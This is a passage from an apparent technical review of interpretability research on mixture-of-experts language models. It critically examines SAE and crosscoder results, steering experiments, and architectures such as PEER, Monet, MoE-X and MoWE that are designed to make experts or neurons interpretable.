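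A difference in activation scale could also skew the counts towards one model. If the dense model's activation vectors were twice as long as the MoE model's, a feature that both models represent equally well would have a dense vector twice as long. Its score would be ½ (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, so it would count as dense-only. The final crosscoder also used BatchTopK, which keeps the latents with the largest values of f_i (‖D_i^A‖ + ‖D_i^B‖) across a batch of tokens, and this too favours the model with longer activations. The paper does not mention rescaling the activations, so it is hard to tell whether the gap between 3,226 dense-only latents and 910 MoE-only ones reflects a difference in features or in scale. If the MoE model had the longer activations, the real gap would be larger than the counts suggest.

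Most of these problems would be easier to address with a control that trains the same crosscoder on two dense models with different random seeds. This would show how many latents appear exclusive to one model even when the architecture is the same. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati compared only one pair of models and did not include this control.

### Are the MoE model's own features more specialized?

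The MoE-only latents were active more often than the shared ones, and the dense-only latents were active less often. A specialized feature is normally active on few tokens. A latent for a particular Java library, for example, should be active less often than a latent for code in general. If frequency does indicate specialization, the dense-only features are more specialized than the MoE-only ones.

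The frequent MoE-only latents may represent routing. Each expert produces its own kind of output, so a latent could represent what is typical of one expert's output and be active on most of the tokens that expert processes. Such a latent would have no counterpart in the dense model and could be active on a large share of tokens without corresponding to any concept in the text. This is a guess, but comparing the latents' activations with the router's choices would be an easy way to check it.

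The researchers did not examine what any latent responds to, and they name this as the next step. Without that analysis, an MoE-only latent could be a concept, a trace of routing or a correction for the crosscoder's errors. Their experiment is best read as showing that a single dictionary can rebuild much of what both models represent. It does not establish that MoE models have fewer features or more specialized ones.

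### SAEs on large MoE models

Other researchers have trained SAEs on much larger MoE models, mostly without a dense model for comparison. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open collections of SAEs, and only one, Qwen-Scope, includes MoE models. None of the five covers Mixtral. Herbst and colleagues compared Mixtral with dense models, but they probed its neurons instead of training an SAE.

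In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) released residual-stream SAEs for every layer of five dense models and two MoE models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Four of the models form two pairs with the same SAE recipe.

| | Qwen3-1.7B (dense) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | Qwen3.5-2B (dense) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (MoE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 28 | 48 | 24 | 40 |
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
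| Latents per SAE | 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Active latents per token | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The models in each pair differ in size. The names of the MoE models indicate about 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion or more, compared with 1.7 or 2 billion in the dense models. Still, researchers could apply the method of Wang, Ge and colleagues to these four models without training anything new. Comparing the two dense models with each other would give one baseline, and comparing the two MoE models would give another. If latents matched much better within an architecture than between architectures, routing would be a plausible cause.

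Deng and colleagues focus on practical uses of the SAEs and do not make this comparison. They released wider SAEs for the MoE models, with 128K latents, to capture finer detail. These wider SAEs are not evidence that MoE models have more features, because the collection has no SAEs of the same relative width for dense models. Almost all the SAEs had very few dead latents, so the standard training method seems to work for both architectures.

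### Comparing reconstruction

SAEs can reconstruct much of the activity in MoE models, but the published figures do not show whether they do so better or worse than in dense models. The SAEs that Lasy and colleagues trained on OLMoE were far more accurate in some layers than in others, so comparing one layer of an MoE model with one layer of a dense model would mean little.

Studies also calculate the figure in different ways, as a researcher who posts as StefanHex has pointed out. Some add up the squared errors over all tokens and divide by the total variance, while others calculate the ratio for each token and average the results. Suppose one token has a variance of 100, another has a variance of 2, and the SAE makes a squared error of 1 on each. The first method gives an unexplained share of 2/102, or about 2%. The second gives the average of 1% and 50%, or about 26%.

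Removing extremely large activations before training could affect dense and MoE models differently. Deng and colleagues removed them, and found them most often in two dense models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. A few such tokens can account for most of the total variance, so keeping them might make one architecture look much easier to reconstruct than the other.

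### Interpreting and steering the latents

There is less evidence on how interpretable the latents are. Neuronpedia is a website where researchers publish SAEs, and its *GPT-OSS-20B* page offers a set that Andy Arditi trained on the model's residual stream. According to Neuronpedia's *Fall Update*, the latents have automatic labels. One is labeled "car models", for example, but Neuronpedia gives no score for how well that label predicts the latent's activity. Even a scored label would need a control, such as the random transformers that Heap and colleagues used.

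Steering is a stronger test because it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers add a latent's direction d to the residual stream,

h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength, and then look at what the model writes. Deng and colleagues used this to reduce endless repetition, a rare failure in which a model repeats the same text over and over. They first looked for latents whose activation rose sharply between the first and last occurrence of a repeated word. In Qwen3-8B, amplifying such latents caused repetition and suppressing them reduced it. The latents were not specific to the failure, since they were also active when a user asked the model to repeat a question.

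The researchers then used steering in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers normally and one with the repetition latents amplified. The steered answer gave training an example of repetition to penalize. This reduced repetition faster than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and to a much lower level, in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Effects on other abilities were mixed in all three.

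This is the closest the steering results come to a matched comparison of dense and MoE models, and the architecture made no obvious difference. However, it covers only one behaviour. The researchers also didn't try repetitive answers from another source, such as simple copying, so it isn't clear whether the training depended on the SAE having found a real feature.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, is the largest open MoE model in this group with published SAEs. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two SAEs, one trained on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics. Goodfire found latents for behaviours such as backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. In one steering example, it amplified a latent for division while the model answered "What is 1024 times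 2?" In another, steering with a latent for answering quickly shortened the model's reasoning.

Steering DeepSeek-R1 was unusual in two ways. Steering failed when Goodfire began at the first token of the response, and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". With some latents, steering too strongly made the model return to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire suspects that training for reasoning caused both effects.

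The architecture could also contribute to the second effect. Steering adds roughly α(w_j · d) to the score that later routers give each expert j, and strong enough steering will change which experts they select. A dense model has no routers to affect in this way. DeepSeek-R1 differs from most steered models in size, training and architecture, so one would have to steer a dense reasoning model to separate these explanations.

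### What this means for frontier models

Several developers, including DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team, disclose that their open-weight models are MoE models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* reports that both gpt-oss models are too. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion (about 4%) per token. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion (about 17%).

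These statements apply only to the models they describe. A developer that releases an open MoE model may use a different architecture for its closed models, or an MoE design with a very different number of experts. SAE results don't show which architecture a closed model uses, because an SAE on the residual stream treats each activation as a list of numbers and works the same way whether experts or a dense layer produced it. OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4, for example, doesn't show whether GPT-4 has experts.

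There is some evidence that large closed models have interpretable features. Willison's *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* quotes OpenAI's description of the latents in its GPT-4 SAE as "oft-interpretable patterns" and notes that Anthropic had announced millions of understandable features in Claude 3 Sonnet a few weeks earlier. Both models are now several generations old, but researchers have also found latents they could describe in dense models, in MoE models of several sizes and in a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It would be surprising if the residual streams of current frontier models contained nothing similar, whatever their architecture.

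Open models are a much weaker guide to how a closed model's features are distributed over its experts, if it has any. Tracing features to experts requires the router's weights, the gate weights and the selected experts' outputs, and outsiders have none of these for a closed model. The open models also differ too much from one another to stand in for it, since experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B seem more selective by domain than those in OLMoE. Qiu and colleagues showed that just computing the load-balancing loss over a larger batch can make experts more selective, and a developer could change that setting without outsiders knowing.

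A frontier model with a few hundred experts per layer would, like the open models, have far more features than experts, so each expert would have to handle many features. Only a researcher with access to the model's router and experts could find out whether each expert's features have a common theme.

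## Architectures with very many small experts

A layer with tens or hundreds of experts has far too many features for each feature to have its own expert, so an obvious response is to build layers with many more experts. The dictionary that Zhuo and colleagues trained for a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 8,000 latents per expert. If the layer had 262,144 experts, the same dictionary would have only four latents per expert. Up to 100 of the dictionary's latents are active for each token, so a layer with one feature per expert would also need to activate about 100 experts per token, instead of the model's eight.

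### Splitting experts into smaller ones

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a model has only 8 or 16 experts, each expert receives tokens that cover many kinds of knowledge and has to store them all in the same parameters, where they are hard to use at the same time. The paper calls this problem "knowledge hybridity". To reduce it, DeepSeekMoE divides each expert into m smaller ones, each with 1/m of the neurons, and activates m times as many. This leaves the number of parameters and the computation unchanged but gives the router far more combinations of experts to choose from.

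The four pieces of a split expert can specialize only if the router learns to use them separately. If the router always selected all four together, with equal gate weights, they would act like the original expert.

Dai and colleagues tested the design on models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Their model, with 63 routed experts and one shared expert, had a prediction loss of 1.808, compared with 1.867 for GShard, an earlier design with 16 larger experts. Performance improved steadily as they split each expert into two and then four pieces.

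Dai and colleagues' evidence for specialization also comes from the loss. For each token, they blocked the experts with the highest scores and let the router choose from the rest. The loss rose more in DeepSeekMoE than in a larger GShard model that had the same loss before any experts were blocked. They conclude that the small experts are less redundant. That seems right, but an expert can be hard to replace and still have several unrelated roles, and they did not examine what the experts respond to.

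DeepSeekMoE limits its 16-billion-parameter model to 64 routed experts per layer because very small experts can make computation less efficient. Using many more experts requires a way to find the right ones with less computation.

### Experts with a single neuron

He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, took the idea to its limit with a layer called PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval). Each of its 1,048,576 experts is a single neuron,

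e_i(x) = σ(u_i · x) v_i,

where u_i is the direction the neuron reads, v_i is the direction it writes and σ is the activation function.

An ordinary router would have to compare each token with a million vectors. PEER avoids this with product keys, a technique from earlier work on memory layers. The experts form a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and each row and column has its own short vector. The router computes a query from x, then compares one half of it with the row vectors and the other half with the column vectors. An expert's score is the sum of its row score and its column score.

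Suppose a grid has three rows with scores of 5, 2 and 1 and three columns with scores of 4, 3 and 0, and the router needs the best two of the nine experts. It keeps the two best rows and the two best columns, which leaves four candidates with scores of 9, 8, 6 and 5, and selects the top two. This method always finds the best two experts. Any expert in the third row scores lower than the two experts above it in the same column, so it can't be in the top two. In the full grid, the router makes 2,048 short comparisons and then ranks 256 candidates to find its top 16. PEER runs eight such searches per token, each with its own query, activating 128 neurons.

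He replaced the feed-forward layer in the middle block of small transformers and compared the results at two training budgets. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on web text.

| Layer in the middle block | 6 × 10¹⁸ operations | 2 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 23.84 | 18.31 |
| 128 full-size experts | 21.41 | 17.12 |
| Product-key memory (retrieves fixed vectors) | 21.92 | 17.36 |
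| PEER | 20.63 | 16.45 |

Increasing the total number of experts from about 16,000 to a million, while keeping 128 active, lowered perplexity from 23.47 to 20.64. The model used practically all of the million experts.

Xu Owen He's aim was efficiency, and his experiments don't test whether the experts are interpretable. An expert with one neuron can still be polysemantic, like a neuron in a dense layer. The best reason to expect otherwise is that Herbst and colleagues found a link between sparser routing and more monosemantic neurons. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) describes another way to select individual neurons. An ordinary router chooses experts, and the layer then uses only the most active neurons in each.

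PEER also needs a lot of memory. Each expert has two vectors of d numbers, so a million experts take 4.3 billion parameters per layer when d = 2,048. Using PEER in all 24 layers of a model of that width would take 103 billion.

### How Monet builds 262,144 experts

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) is an architecture designed to make experts monosemantic. Each layer has 262,144 experts but doesn't store them separately. It stores two sets of 512 parts, and every pair with one part from each set forms an expert (512 × 512 = 262,144).

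In the horizontal version, one part reads and the other writes:

E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j.

U_i maps the token's vector to a few neurons, V_j maps their activations back to d coordinates, and b_i and c_j are biases. The vertical version cuts each expert lengthwise, so that each part supplies half of the neurons and half of the output coordinates. Without biases, the two halves of the output are

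first half: V¹¹_i σ(U¹_i x) + V¹²_i σ(U²_j x)

second half: V²¹_j σ(U¹_i x) + V²²_j σ(U²_j x).

For a small case, take d = 4, two neurons per expert and three parts in each set, which gives nine experts.

| Design | Calculation | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine separate experts | 9 × (8 to read + 8 to write) | 144 |
| Horizontal | 3 reading parts × 8 + 3 writing parts × 8 | 48 |
| Vertical | 6 parts × (4 to read + 4 to write) | 48 |

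With 30 parts in each set, there would be 900 experts and 480 weights, which is a hundred times as many experts with only ten times as many weights. The parameter count therefore grows with the square root of the number of experts. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet model, d is 2,048 and each expert has 16 neurons. Building the experts from 1,024 parts takes 33.6 million weights per layer, compared with 17.2 billion for separate experts.

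The saving comes from sharing neurons between experts, since a layer has only 8,192 neurons and each belongs to 512 experts. An expert could therefore be monosemantic even if its neurons are not. Suppose the router gives one of an expert's two parts a high score for chemistry and cooking, and the other a high score for chemistry and law. Only chemistry gives both parts a high score, so the pair responds to a single concept. Because experts share parts, switching off one expert blocks only that combination, and other experts still use both parts.

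### Routing and training losses

Monet's router scores the two sets separately, as in PEER, but then keeps every pair of the selected parts instead of ranking the pairs. Each pair's weight is the product of its parts' weights. In the three-by-three example, a softmax over the two best rows gives weights of 0.953 and 0.047, and a softmax over the two best columns gives 0.731 and 0.269. The four active experts therefore have weights of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. The 1.4-billion-parameter model does this eight times per token, with separate router vectors each time. To save parameters and computation, it reuses the routing weights across four layers. An expert number in the paper's examples therefore refers to the same position in four layers, each with its own expert parameters.

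Monet computes all the parts and multiplies the unselected ones by zero, which was more practical on the hardware than skipping them. Its routing therefore doesn't save computation, and its 1.4-billion-parameter model needs about 8% more computation than the comparable dense model.

The training objective adds two penalties to the usual prediction loss:

L = L_LM + λ L_unif + λ L_amb, with λ = 0.001.

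The uniformity loss L_unif is the average of −log g over all the parts, where g is a part's routing weight. It is lowest when the router uses all parts equally. The ambiguity loss L_amb is the average of 1 − max g over the two sets and the eight searches. It is lowest when a single part in each set gets all the weight. In the example, L_amb would be (0.047 + 0.269)/2 = 0.158. In the trained model, L_amb was 0.611 without the penalties and 0.497 with them. With the penalties, the best part in each set therefore received about half the weight on average, and the strongest pair in a search perhaps a quarter.

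Neither penalty directly rewards monosemanticity. A part that gets all the weight for both tortoises and tax law would satisfy the ambiguity loss perfectly. Having so many experts is meant to remove the need to combine unrelated concepts.

### Language-model quality

Park and colleagues trained Monet in three sizes, along with dense models based on the Llama architecture, each on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, with zero and with five worked examples in the prompt.

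| Monet / dense parameters | Examples in prompt | Dense | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 850M / 770M | 0 | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| | 5 | 49.2% | 48.5% | 46.6% |
| 1.4B / 1.3B | 0 | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.3% |
| | 5 | 51.8% | 51.0% | 48.7% |
| 4.1B / 3.8B | 0 | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| | 5 | 56.7% | 55.0% | 53.5% |

The dense models did better in every comparison despite being slightly smaller, and the gap did not close as the models grew. Park and colleagues call their models competitive, which is fair for the vertical version.

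They contrast this small drop in performance with the drop caused by SAEs. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of Gemma 2 2B, a dense model from Google, with SAE reconstructions, its average score fell from 57.1% to 47.3%. The comparison overstates Monet's advantage, because researchers can use an SAE without leaving its reconstructions in the model, as Deng and colleagues did when they steered Qwen models.

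### Are the individual experts monosemantic?

Park and colleagues support the claim mainly with selected examples, each listing the tokens that received an expert's highest routing weights. Some are convincing. Expert 73,329 responds to the names of American states, including "Iowa", "Va." and "New Mexico". Another expert responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian" and "Bayes Theorem" but apparently not in "Bay Area".

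Other experts fit their labels less well. The expert for "chemical compounds" responds to SO₂ and CCl₄, but also to "Formula F1" and "Formula F2" in a text about plant nutrition, so it may detect letters followed by numbers. The expert for "Bay areas" responds to "Water" in seven of its ten examples, mostly in the names of regional water authorities.

The appendix has clearer cases of mixing. One expert labeled "biology" responds to the word piece "tort" in "tortoiseshell", "tortured" and "tortilla", and to parts of "suturing" and "couture". An expert labeled "economics" responds to "Obamacare", "insider trading" and "Inspector Morse". Both seem to depend on spelling more than on subject. Having 262,144 experts per layer therefore doesn't guarantee that each represents one concept.

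Park and colleagues also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts. They gave it the average embedding of the tokens that activated an expert and asked what this "word" meant. One description of an expert that responds to "cartilage" was "a thin, flexible, and protective membrane", which is related but wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they did not evaluate such descriptions quantitatively. Running an automatic interpretation test on randomly chosen experts, as other researchers have done for SAE latents, would show how common the clear examples are.

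### Removing a subject

The more systematic evidence comes from switching off groups of experts. Park and colleagues sorted MMLU questions into 14 domains and assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, about 32% of the roughly 1.57 million experts in the six groups of layers met this criterion for some domain. The number assigned to each domain ranged from 11,045 for "other" to 118,407 for history. They switched off one domain's experts at a time and tested the model on all 14 domains.

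They did the same with three other models, though the criteria differed. No OLMoE expert met the criterion used for Monet, so in that model they removed the experts that were most often the top choice for each domain. Averaging their results over the 14 removals gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | What they switched off | Target domain | Other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
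| Monet 1.4B | Experts | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama-style 1.3B | Neurons | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | Experts | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B with SAEs | Latents | −4.2 | −4.0 |

Monet's removals were clearly the most selective. The 13 removals aimed at other subjects also serve as a control, because removing a different group of experts usually reduces performance in a domain only slightly.

The comparison with SAEs is misleading, however, because it measures the drop in accuracy from the original Gemma model, and most of that drop comes from inserting the SAEs. Suppressing the latents after the SAEs were inserted lowered accuracy in the target domain by only about 0.3 points. Since this removed hardly any knowledge, the experiment provides little evidence about whether suppressing SAE latents can remove knowledge selectively.

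Monet's own results are also weaker in some domains than the average suggests. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-choice questions. Monet scored only 25.3% in mathematics before the removal, so its fall to 22.2% doesn't show a loss of mathematical knowledge. Engineering has only 145 questions, and its fall of 4.1 points was only six answers. The evidence from biology is better. Accuracy fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, which left about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing, so the biology experts contributed to the answers but didn't hold everything the model knew about biology.

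The results also don't establish that individual experts are monosemantic. A group of 39,551 biology experts could produce this pattern even if each expert mixed several biological concepts.

### Removing a programming language

The effects were much larger in CodeMonet, a 1.4-billion-parameter version that Park and colleagues trained on code. They used the same criterion to find experts for six programming languages. For each problem, they estimated the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would pass the tests.

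| Language removed | Share of experts | Score before | Score after | Average change in the other five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 3.6% | 31.6% | 1.1% | −1.1 points |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4% | 12.2% | −1.8 |
| Java | 5.2% | 28.7% | 8.4% | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4% | 21.3% | −1.4 |
| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0% | 1.2% | −0.6 |
| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2% | 1.6% | −1.1 |

Removing the Java experts had the largest side effect, a 5.3-point drop in Python. Otherwise, the model could lose almost all of its ability in Python, Lua or PHP and still program about as well in the other languages.

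Without its Python experts, the model may have lost mainly Python's notation. It answered one Python problem with a shell script that starts web servers and another with a C-style main function. The Python experts that Park and colleagues show also respond to details of syntax, such as the word "from" at the start of a file. Since performance in other languages hardly dropped, the knowledge of how to solve a programming problem probably lies elsewhere in the model.

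### Removing toxic text

To reduce toxic output, the researchers ranked experts by the correlation between their routing weights and the toxicity of the text. They gave the model 1,200 challenging prompts and generated 25 continuations for each. When they removed 4.1% of the experts, the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 93% to 77%, and average accuracy on the eight general tests stayed at 47.8%. Removing 14.4% of the experts lowered the share to 56% but also lowered average accuracy to 46.7%, with accuracy on one of the tests, HellaSwag, falling from 52.9% to 49.4%.

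Toxicity was harder to separate than a programming language, and the more thorough removal did some general damage. The selection method is one likely reason. An expert for words such as "diseases" and "infections" had a correlation of 0.34 with toxicity, almost the same as the 0.35 for an expert that responds to "idiot". Removing both would reduce insults but could also remove harmless medical knowledge, and the eight general tests might not detect that loss.

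### An attempt at SAE-like experts

*Interpretable by Construction*, a 2026 status report posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a project that builds on PEER and Monet. The goal is a language model whose own components resemble SAE latents, so that researchers would not need to extract a dictionary afterwards. The router first chooses among pools of experts and then among the tiny experts in a pool. Each expert reads one direction and writes one direction, and up to 12 experts are active per layer for each token.

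The pools specialized by domain without any labels. Some handled code, and others biomedical text or academic citations. The author does not claim that the individual experts are monosemantic, or that the topics they activate on explain what they compute. The post gives no measurements, so it is hard to judge how cleanly even the pools separate by domain.

A commenter warned that, in any such design, training a model only to predict text could move superposition from single experts into combinations of them. For example, one expert alone might mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". Each expert could seem to have a fairly clear meaning in its strongest examples and still be misleading when active with the other. Monet seems vulnerable to the same problem because it activates many pairs of parts for every token.

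The author proposed checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. This would find such codes, but it would also flag monosemantic experts for words that often appear together, such as "dog" and "leash." A better test would check whether the effect of two experts together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

The author's experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs. Before trusting the approach to scale, the author would want to see it work with at least 8 billion parameters. Monet's largest model has about 4 billion, and the removal experiments used the 1.4-billion-parameter versions. Those models were trained on 100 billion tokens, about a fiftieth as many as OLMoE.

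## Sparse wide experts and routed dictionaries

Monet and PEER use very small experts so that each has few concepts to represent. Another approach is to let each expert handle many concepts but try to make its individual neurons interpretable. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with an architecture called MoE-X and tests it on chess games and ordinary text.

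### An MoE layer as one wide network

Any MoE layer is equivalent to a single large feed-forward network in which most neurons are zero. Let a_j be the list of neuron activations in expert j, and W_j the matrix that maps them to the output. The gate weight g_j is a single number, so multiplying the expert's output by it has the same effect as multiplying each neuron by it:

y = Σ g_j (W_j a_j) = Σ W_j (g_j a_j) = W z.

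W contains all the matrices W_j side by side. The list z contains the scaled activations of all the experts, with zeros for those the router did not select. Suppose there are three experts with two neurons each, and the router selects the first two with gate weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If their activations are (3, 0) and (1, 2), then z is (2.1, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0, 0).

This holds for every MoE layer, so it isn't enough to make the neurons interpretable. Yang and colleagues argue that width gives more features their own neuron, while sparse activation reduces interference between features. In preliminary tests on dense chess models, widening the feed-forward layers made the neurons easier to interpret. Limiting the number of active neurons usually helped too, but the sparsest setting was not always the best.

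A standard MoE layer is wide, but it is sparse only in which experts it selects. Almost every neuron inside a selected expert is active. MoE-X therefore uses the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero. In the chess model, the two selected experts had 4,096 neurons in total, of which an average of 166 were active. With GELU, a smoother function, 4,091 were nonzero. Part of the difference arises because GELU turns many negative values into small numbers instead of exact zeros, and these still count as nonzero.

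### Choosing the sparsest experts

MoE-X uses each expert's own weights, instead of separate router vectors, to estimate how many of that expert's neurons a token would activate. It then selects the experts with the lowest estimates.

Before the ReLU, neuron m has the value h_m = Σ w_mi x_i, where w_mi is its weight for coordinate i of the input. Yang and colleagues treat the weights for coordinate i as random draws from a normal distribution, with the mean μ_i and variance σ_i² that they have across the expert's neurons. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so h_m has

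mean μ_h = Σ μ_i x_i and variance σ_h² = Σ σ_i² x_i².

A neuron is active if h_m is positive, which has probability Φ(μ_h/σ_h), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert with D neurons should therefore have about D Φ(μ_h/σ_h) active ones. The routing score is

s = −erf(μ_h / (√2 σ_h)) = 1 − 2Φ(μ_h/σ_h),

where erf is the error function. The score is 1 if the estimate is that no neurons will be active, 0 if it is half of them and −1 if it is all of them. For example, an expert with 2,048 neurons, μ_h = −1 and σ_h = 1 should have about 325 active neurons and scores 0.68. If μ_h were 0.5, it should have about 1,416 and would score −0.38.

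The estimate was accurate, with a correlation stronger than −0.95 between the scores and the actual number of active neurons. Training also adjusts the experts' weights through the score, so raising an expert's score makes its activations sparser. ReLU experts averaged 166 active neurons with this method, compared with 313 with a standard router.

However, the rule doesn't directly favour the most relevant expert. An expert with many chemistry neurons would have more of them active on a chemistry token, which would lower its score. An expert with no active neurons would get the highest score but contribute nothing. The prediction loss and a load-balancing loss have to prevent such outcomes during training.

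### Results on chess

Chess is useful for testing interpretability because researchers can determine every piece's position, while the model receives only a text record of the moves. Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models on this text and asked whether neurons in the sixth layer represented the board. They used 768 properties, one for each combination of 12 piece types and 64 squares.

Coverage is the average F1 score of the best single neuron for each property. Board reconstruction uses only neurons that indicate a property with a precision of at least 0.95, and measures how well they predict the whole board. The models in the table have similar numbers of active parameters.

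| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X was clearly better than the standard MoE model only at reconstruction, and most of that gain came from ReLU. Adding ReLU to the standard model raised its reconstruction score to 0.829, and the new routing rule then raised it only to 0.840. Oddly, ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model.

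The starting weights mattered more than the routing rule. Yang and colleagues started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model, a method called upcycling. When they trained it from scratch instead, its reconstruction score was 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model with extra training. They argue that training from scratch puts MoE models at a disadvantage because each expert learns from only some of the tokens. But they describe upcycling only for MoE-X, so if the other MoE models started from scratch, part of MoE-X's lead could come from its starting weights.

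The MoE models also had more neurons to choose from, and the best of a larger set tends to score higher. MoE-X had 16,384 neurons in the layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense model. In a preliminary test, a dense model with 8,192 neurons had a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.428 for MoE-X. The settings may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that width can help without routing.

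Monet and PEER both scored below the dense GELU model. Yang and colleagues suspect that product keys prevent the experts in these models from working independently. The result suggests that tiny experts don't necessarily have readable neurons, but it doesn't show whether Monet's experts are monosemantic, because each neuron in Monet belongs to many experts.

### Results on text

For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues trained models of two sizes on a web dataset. The MoE models have eight experts per layer, and two are active. The table shows perplexity on two test sets.

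| Model | Active parameters | OpenWebText | WikiText-103 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 22.83 | 49.89 |
| GPT-2 Small with SAE reconstructions | 124M | 31.60 | 55.33 |
| Standard MoE, small | 180M | 18.36 | 45.22 |
| MoE-X, small | 180M | 19.42 | 43.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 354M | 17.19 | 37.87 |
| Standard MoE, medium | 555M | 15.43 | 35.41 |
| MoE-X, medium | 555M | 14.78 | 35.01 |

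MoE-X was about as good as the standard MoE model, with lower perplexity in three of eight comparisons across four test sets. Both were better than GPT-2 but used about 50% more active parameters.

The researchers measured interpretability by running automatic interpretation on 1,000 random neurons or latents from each model, with Llama 3.1 70B both writing and testing the descriptions. The test passages covered the whole range of activation strengths, a stricter test than using only the strongest examples. MoE-X Small did about as well as an SAE on GPT-2 Small, and MoE-X Medium did better.

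The examples show that each neuron in an expert can be specific even when the expert as a whole responds to a mix of patterns. In MoE-X Small, expert 2 has one neuron for times of day, another for hyphenated words and a third for repeated punctuation marks. Most of the published examples are surface patterns like these, so they provide little evidence about more abstract features.

Yang and colleagues see more structure in the chess model, where the neurons of four of the eight experts formed clusters when plotted by their input weights. The routing rule might produce such clusters whatever the neurons represent, because an expert's score depends on the average of its neurons' weights, and experts need different averages to be selected for different tokens.

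### Is MoE-X more interpretable than an SAE?

The claim that MoE-X surpasses SAEs on text depends on comparing models of very different sizes. MoE-X Medium has more than four times as many active parameters as GPT-2 Small, which supplied the SAE's activations. At the smaller size, MoE-X and the SAE were about equal. An SAE on GPT-2 Medium would have been a fairer comparison, and one on MoE-X itself would show how much structure can't be seen in its individual neurons.

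The units also came from different places, the SAE features from the residual stream and the MoE-X neurons from a single feed-forward layer. A layer's neurons might be easier or harder to describe than features of the whole stream. The SAE also seems to have been poor, since inserting its reconstructions raised perplexity on OpenWebText by 38%.

The chess results are mixed too. An SAE with 4,096 latents had a coverage of 0.45, slightly above MoE-X's 0.428 in the main comparison. MoE-X did better in a separate comparison with equal total parameters.

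Yang and colleagues also point out that an SAE always loses some information about a model's computation, while MoE-X's own neurons lose none. This is true of any model's neurons, including those of an ordinary dense model, so it is an advantage only if people can understand most of MoE-X's neurons. The random sample shows that these neurons are about as easy to describe as SAE latents, but not that they are monosemantic.

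### One output coordinate per expert

*Mixture of Wide Experts* describes a layer, called MoWE, in which each expert reads the whole input but writes only to coordinates that no other expert in the layer can use.

The main MoWE model has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 768 experts per layer, so each expert has one output coordinate. The output at coordinate e is

y_e = g_e(x) u_e(x) if the router selects expert e, and 0 otherwise,

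where u_e(x) is a single number that the expert computes with eight neurons. The router selects 38 experts per token, so each layer changes at most 38 of the 768 coordinates through its experts. In the first example of the layer equation, A wrote (2, 0) and B wrote (1, 3), so their outputs overlapped in the first coordinate. In a MoWE layer, A could write only to the first coordinate and B only to the second.

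The researchers call these output values native coordinates because the model uses them directly, whereas an SAE learns its latents after the model is trained. The coordinates of an ordinary residual stream are largely arbitrary, but rotating a MoWE layer's output would mix the contributions of different experts, so there is reason to expect its coordinates to be meaningful.

A small artificial task separates the effects of routing and writing. One of 32 hidden causes generated each input, and three kinds of model predicted other data from the same cause. All three were equally accurate, and the standard MoE and MoWE routers selected experts by cause to almost the same degree, but MoWE's individual coordinates were more specific to a single cause. Routing by cause was therefore not enough to separate the causes by coordinate. This measure favours MoWE, because the standard MoE could have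 separated the causes along directions that don't match its coordinates.

### How readable the coordinates are

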